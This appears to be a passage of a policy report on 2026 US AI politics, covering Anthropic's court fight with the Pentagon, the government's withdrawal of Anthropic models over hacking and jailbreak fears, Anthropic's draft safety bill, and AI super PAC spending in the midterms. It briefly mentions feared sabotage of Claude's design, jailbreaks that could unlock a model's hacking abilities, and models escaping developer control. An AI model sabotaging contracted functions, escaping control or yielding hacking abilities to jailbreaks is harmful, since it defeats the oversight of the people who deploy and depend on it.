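Two courts, applying different laws, reached different conclusions about the government's conduct. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She wrote that its actions rested on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She also pointed out that the department had kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). This suggests that officials did not really fear sabotage.

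On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing functions the contract allowed (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

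The Katsas opinion shows that a regulator and a customer can draw opposite conclusions from the same costly signal. By its refusal, Anthropic gave up revenue to show that it would enforce limits on its technology, and the majority treated that willingness as a reason for the government to distrust it. An AI company is unusually exposed to such distrust because it can alter its product after selling it, and the customer may be unable to tell. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models were too large and opaque for the department to evaluate like ordinary hardware.

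Anthropic wanted the government to accept two limits. The government refused both and stopped using Anthropic's products. There is no evidence that Anthropic influenced the department's terms.

### The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The executive branch's clearest intervention in the release of AI models was an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Anthropic triggered the order by announcing in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The order asked companies to give the government 30 days with their most capable models before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, but the White House withdrew it on 21 May after the president worried about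 competition with China, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

The order expressly ruled out a compulsory licence. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed to the more practical problem that a major developer could decline to take part.

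The government soon used another power, export controls, to stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around safeguards, that could give unauthorised users access to the model's hacking abilities. An official told Axios that the administration had already asked Anthropic to pause the release and that Anthropic had not agreed.

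The models returned on 1 July, but by then OpenAI had faced a similar intervention. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI objected to making "this kind of government access process" the long-term default, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). The administration approved a general release on 8 July. In August it finished the voluntary framework that its June order required but did not publish it.

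Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result "de facto" licensing. A company can in theory ignore the voluntary process, but it has seen what happened to a competitor that did not do as the government asked. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a different political starting point. "De facto licensing" is slightly too strong a term, because a licence normally comes with published conditions and a right of appeal, and companies in this system have no public standard to meet.

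Anthropic had long wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models, and in June the government stopped two models. It did so through a sudden order rather than the legal process Anthropic wanted, with tests and protection from arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos came shortly before the change in policy, and officials responded to the danger the warnings described. But a model that could find thousands of security flaws would probably have alarmed the government whoever announced it, so the timing and the officials' response are weak evidence that Anthropic's safety narrative changed policy.

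There is no evidence that OpenAI's objection changed the framework, but secrecy would hide any influence, because nobody outside the process can compare the objection with the text.

### Whether a safety reputation helped

Anthropic is the company best known for its safety narrative, and in 2026 the executive branch twice treated it worse than OpenAI. This suggests that the reputation hurt Anthropic, and there is some direct evidence that at least one senior official held its warnings against it. In October 2025, David Sacks accused the company of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

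However, Anthropic and OpenAI also behaved differently. Anthropic refused the department's contract terms and did not pause its release, while OpenAI signed a contract and limited GPT-5.6 when the government asked. A company with no interest in safety might have been treated the same way if it had refused twice. Political hostility was also present. Amodei had urged friends to vote against Trump in 2024, and Anthropic had hired several officials from the Biden administration.

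The restrictions on GPT-5.6 show that Anthropic was not the administration's only target, but they do not show that the government treated the companies equally. OpenAI kept its product limited for 12 days after a request, while Anthropic had to withdraw two products that customers were already using. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, went further and thought the restrictions settled whether the administration was singling out Anthropic or setting a policy for the whole industry.

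Companies without a strong safety narrative did not get what they wanted either. Much of the industry had counted on Trump's early hands-off approach, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described the industry as "reeling" by the end of June. Anthropic's safety reputation probably did not protect it from the executive branch, and its open disagreement with the administration probably did it more harm than the reputation did.

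### The reception of the September proposals

Trump dismissed the fears in Amodei's essay of 12 September as "a hoax" two days later. On 29 September, with Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg at the White House, Trump announced voluntary measures that included outside safety assessments. These resemble the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed, but Amodei wanted the government to require evaluators. The outcome was closer to Meta's position than to Anthropic's, and closest to what Trump already believed. There is no evidence that the essay moved Trump towards binding rules, and only weak evidence that it influenced the voluntary measures.

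Congress was more receptive, but much of its activity had begun before the essay. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. By 15 September the annual defence bill included a measure from two senators that would let AI companies share information about certain dangers without breaking competition law, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Amodei had named competition law as an obstacle to a slowdown, but his essay had appeared only three days earlier, too late to have produced the measure. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the companies did not need the measure to cooperate on safety.

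Lehane was in Washington that week and offered to support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risk, saying "Whatever we can get through". His offer makes it unlikely that OpenAI was holding out for one perfectly tailored law. But it also committed OpenAI to little at the time, because the House was about to leave until after the elections and few people expected a bill to pass that year.

Critics suspected that the companies wanted to regulate their competitors. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading laboratories could keep those laboratories ahead. Supporters of open models worried that enforcing a slowdown might mean restricting the cheap Chinese models that many American businesses use, since China was unlikely to join. Those businesses would then have to buy more from companies like Anthropic.

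Anthropic's approaching share sale increased the suspicion. Olson reported that the company was expected to seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. At that valuation, a rule that raised the company's value by 1% would be worth $20 billion to its owners, so Anthropic had a real financial motive. But the sale also gave Anthropic a reason to keep quiet, because investors do not usually pay more for a company whose chief executive says its main product should develop more slowly.

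The critics had identified an incentive for regulatory capture, but in September there was no law to judge. The text of a bill soon became available, and it was a better test than the incentive alone.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

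Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers as SB 53, but for a different purpose. In SB 53 they define the risks that a company must assess and report on, so the low threshold creates a duty even when the harm is a remote possibility. In Anthropic's draft they define what the government must prove before it can act, and the danger must also be imminent. Suppose tests suggest a 2% chance that someone will use a model within a year to kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths, four times the threshold, but a judge might reasonably decide that a 2% chance is not an imminent risk.

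Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to make its case in a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
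| Blocking a model | The government could block one that posed a significant catastrophic risk | Only a court could, after a petition from the Commerce Department | Easier than under Anthropic's draft |
| Outside evaluators | Independent, with safeguards such as random assignment | Register with the department and certify themselves | Must meet standards or hold a licence |
| State laws on advanced AI | Stay unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Give way, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Give way, without that further limit on states |

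An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft bill only partly matches the framework. Both provide for outside evaluation and some power to block a model, but that power is much harder to use under the bill.

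The rules for evaluators also look weaker. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. This would prevent crude bribes but would not stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks. The department could not respond by setting standards, because the draft would never give it that power.

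The case for involving a court is reasonable. The government had punished Anthropic in February and forced it to withdraw two models in June, and neither decision followed a published standard. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would presumably have needed a judge's approval before forcing the withdrawal. That would guard against the political favouritism Amodei had warned about. But the draft requires the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, and Calvin pointed out that it does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. A fair procedure would require the court to consider both.

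Hashim also found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including good provisions on company security and the automation of AI research. These improvements are evidence against the view that the draft was purely an attempt to avoid regulation. Mowshowitz's more specific explanation was that Anthropic had come to fear the government's power over Anthropic itself more than the government's inability to control everyone else. This explanation fits the company's experience in 2026 better than a long-planned scheme for regulatory capture does.

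The draft still gives critics better evidence than the September essay did. It would replace state laws with a federal system that officials could not tighten without a new act of Congress, which might prevent stricter rules for years. The draft was still only a proposal in circulation, so it rates as no evidence of influence on Congress. The criticism did influence Anthropic, whose head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had conceded by 20 October that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

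## AI money in the 2026 US elections

AI executives and investors spent heavily to influence the elections of 3 November 2026, in which Americans chose the Congress that will consider Anthropic's draft bill and rival proposals. The results give little sign that an industry most voters distrust can make up for that distrust with money and help elect enough friendly legislators to avoid strict regulation. Most of the AI money in close November races backed candidates who lost, but nearly all of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress.

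### Two networks with opposite aims

Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), which used a tracker run by the writer Molly White. A widely quoted figure of $250 million includes about $170 million from cryptocurrency super PACs, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows. The cryptocurrency groups wanted different laws from the AI groups.

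Two AI networks did most of the fighting over regulation, and each had one arm for each party.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Dario Amodei ($1 million), and Anthropic ($20 million to a related non-profit, not for use in elections) |
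| Aim | Light regulation and a single national standard | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Leading the Future describes its goal as a "responsible national framework", according to The Next Web (2026). In April, it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). But by mid-October it had spent only $28.4 million and had reported no new donations in the previous quarter (Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026)). Announced funds can frighten politicians even if the group never spends them, but they are a poor measure of what happened in the elections.

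Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and wealthy individuals had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors. This is a total of donations, whereas the $79 million is spending on congressional races. Campaign Legal Center argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters and that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The study came out five weeks before the election, so it could not test this argument against the results.

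The filings are also incomplete. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and the Campaign Legal Center alleged in a May complaint that this hid which consultants and advertisers did the work. The Federal Election Commission lacked enough members to act on the complaint, so nobody has established whether the arrangement broke the law.

Much of the advertising made no case for trusting AI. Before a Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). It praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" but never mentioned AI. Gober won the nomination, which could help the industry gain a friendly vote in Congress, but his win is not evidence that voters had accepted AI companies.

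### The New York primary

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future had made him its first target in November 2025, when he was far from the front-runner. The attention helped his campaign at first, according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025).

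The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, 42% of their total spending on primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him, and Public First spent most of the rest in his favour. Fortune's (2026) total of $27 million includes spending by other groups that supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

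Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, and he lost, but its money may not have caused his defeat, since his supporters spent more. The winner, Lasher, also supports regulation. He had campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. On election night he told the two companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

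Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes the spending as partly a way to send a message. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that an $8 million campaign might follow. Any deterrent effect would be hard to measure, because a legislator who decides against writing a bill leaves no record of it. The spending may also have worked against the industry. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that it made AI a more visible issue for voters, and Bores said much the same after losing.

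### The November results

Both networks spent much less after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Some of its choices had little to do with its original aim, such as the $200,000 it spent on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

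Its largest spending on a close race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to the network supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. The table shows this and other competitive races, using figures from Sataua and White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
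|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), and $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
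| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, and $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation | Buckhout conceded |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
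| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

The networks backed opposing candidates in Florida. Leading the Future's candidate, Moskowitz, won with less than a third as much AI money behind him as his opponent, but he was a sitting Democrat in a year that favored Democrats. In Nebraska, crypto groups spent $13.5 million against Ricketts's opponent, so Public First can claim little credit for the result.

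Public First reportedly backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future did better in primaries. By July, 25 of its 28 candidates had won theirs and one had lost, according to a press article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Such win rates are weak evidence of influence, because a super PAC can raise its rate by backing people who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the main crypto network, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If its money had no effect and the competitive races were coin tosses, its side would still have won the 74 and about nine of the 18. That total of about 83 is one fewer than the 84 in White's count.

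Public First's 10 out of 17 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 17 were favourites. Combined figures for crypto and AI are no more helpful. By the day after the election, crypto and AI groups had lost nine competitive races on which they had spent $74.7 million, but White's race-by-race figures suggest that AI groups spent only about $7 million of that.

Money spent on a safe seat may still influence the legislator, who may be grateful for it or fear that it will go to a challenger next time. The election results test whether AI money can sway voters, but they do not show whether the winners will vote differently on AI bills.

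### Whether AI money cost candidates votes

AI money could also have harmed the candidates it was meant to help. Data for Progress surveyed over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had helped (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026)). Guardrails Alliance, which commissioned the poll, is itself a super PAC concerned with AI, so the result may apply to its own money too.

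The figure probably overstates the damage. Many respondents would never have voted for the candidate anyway, and most voters don't know who paid for an advertisement. They are more likely to find out if an opponent tells them, as Andrews did in South Carolina. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* campaign, which openly aimed to make Leading the Future "toxic", also brought together more than 50 groups to ask politicians to refuse the network's support. Kolcava thought this kind of organised pressure more effective than shifts in public opinion.

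The simplest explanation for the losses is that Democrats had a very good year. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that they won control of Congress, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had rewarded support for AI safety, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. Graham's defeat was surprising, but Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, where White lists no AI spending, and in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000.

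Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) gives AI a larger role. The magazine had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". The article does not report how many House Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If the share was similar, being a booster made no difference. A fairer test would compare boosters and sceptics of the same party in equally close districts.

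Anger over data centres almost certainly mattered. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan, and these votes are better evidence than the congressional races because they didn't involve a candidate or party. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, far more than AI super PACs spent on all their races. The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption", and that voters saw builders getting tax breaks while electricity bills rose. Candidates backed by AI money were easy targets for that argument, even if the money came from people mainly interested in rules for advanced models.

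Some Democrats may simply have been better candidates. The Bench's *Election Night 2026* (2026) says that 15 of the 16 Democrats it supported won or were leading, and that they did better than other Democrats in similar races. The Bench exists to find strong candidates, so it has an interest in this explanation. It also compares several of its candidates' results with those from 2024, so their gains, including James Talarico's 25.5 points in Texas, partly reflect the national swing.

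These explanations overlap and cannot be separated because so few close races attracted much AI money. The results show that the money was not enough to outweigh the other influences on voters, but not that it hurt Graham, who might have lost by the same 4.4 points without it.

### How the networks explained the outcome

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That fairly describes Leading the Future's losses but leaves out the Republicans Public First supported who also lost. Carson, who speaks for the network, had earlier called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", in an article that the advocacy group Encode reposted. He said pressure from Public First's super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future.

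Another explanation for that distance is the reaction to the donations. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and that another major donor, Ron Conway, regretted giving to the network. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

According to White, the crypto and AI industries do not accept that they lost. Leading the Future could point to Bores's defeat and to the many candidates it backed who won primaries and safe seats. This is a weak defence by the group's own original standard, because it set out to discourage regulation, and support for regulation grew while its donors were leaving.

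### What election spending does to a safety company's credibility

When Anthropic announced its $20 million donation in February, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups that opposed AI regulation (WYSU (2026)). This argument is reasonable, because if only the opponents of regulation spend money, legislators will learn that writing an AI law is dangerous and that nobody will defend them.

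Anthropic restricted its donation to education and public awareness, but a restricted gift can still free other money for elections. Suppose a non-profit has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. A restricted gift of $20 million could pay for all the education, which would free the $10 million set aside for it to be spent on elections. Public First Action, the non-profit that received Anthropic's donation, gave nearly $10 million in one quarter to the super PAC that supported Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That money may not have come from Anthropic, but voters could not check, because the source of the network's election money was still undisclosed in May, according to the forum post *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*. This is awkward for Anthropic, which wants AI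 developers to be more transparent.

The donation is also a weak signal of Anthropic's motives, because it cost the company little relative to its size. The $20 million was a thousandth of 1% of the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic was expected to seek. A company that wanted rules to burden its rivals could afford that as easily as one that sincerely feared a catastrophe.

Election spending can also change how people interpret a company's warnings. Lasher treated both sides as big AI companies that wanted to choose a member of Congress, although one side wanted stricter rules. In October Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of both California bills on advanced AI. Nothing suggests that Wiener wrote the bills in return for support, and Wiener had worked on AI safety long before the donation. But the next legislator who negotiates a bill with Anthropic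 will know that a network the company helps fund may later spend millions on their campaign. People who already suspect regulatory capture will find that harder to dismiss.

OpenAI has a different credibility problem. It supported New York's law on advanced AI, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund an $8 million campaign against the man who wrote it. Brockman gave the money personally, and a company does not control how its executives spend their own money. Still, a legislator judging what OpenAI wants could reasonably give more weight to the $8 million than to the company's policy papers.
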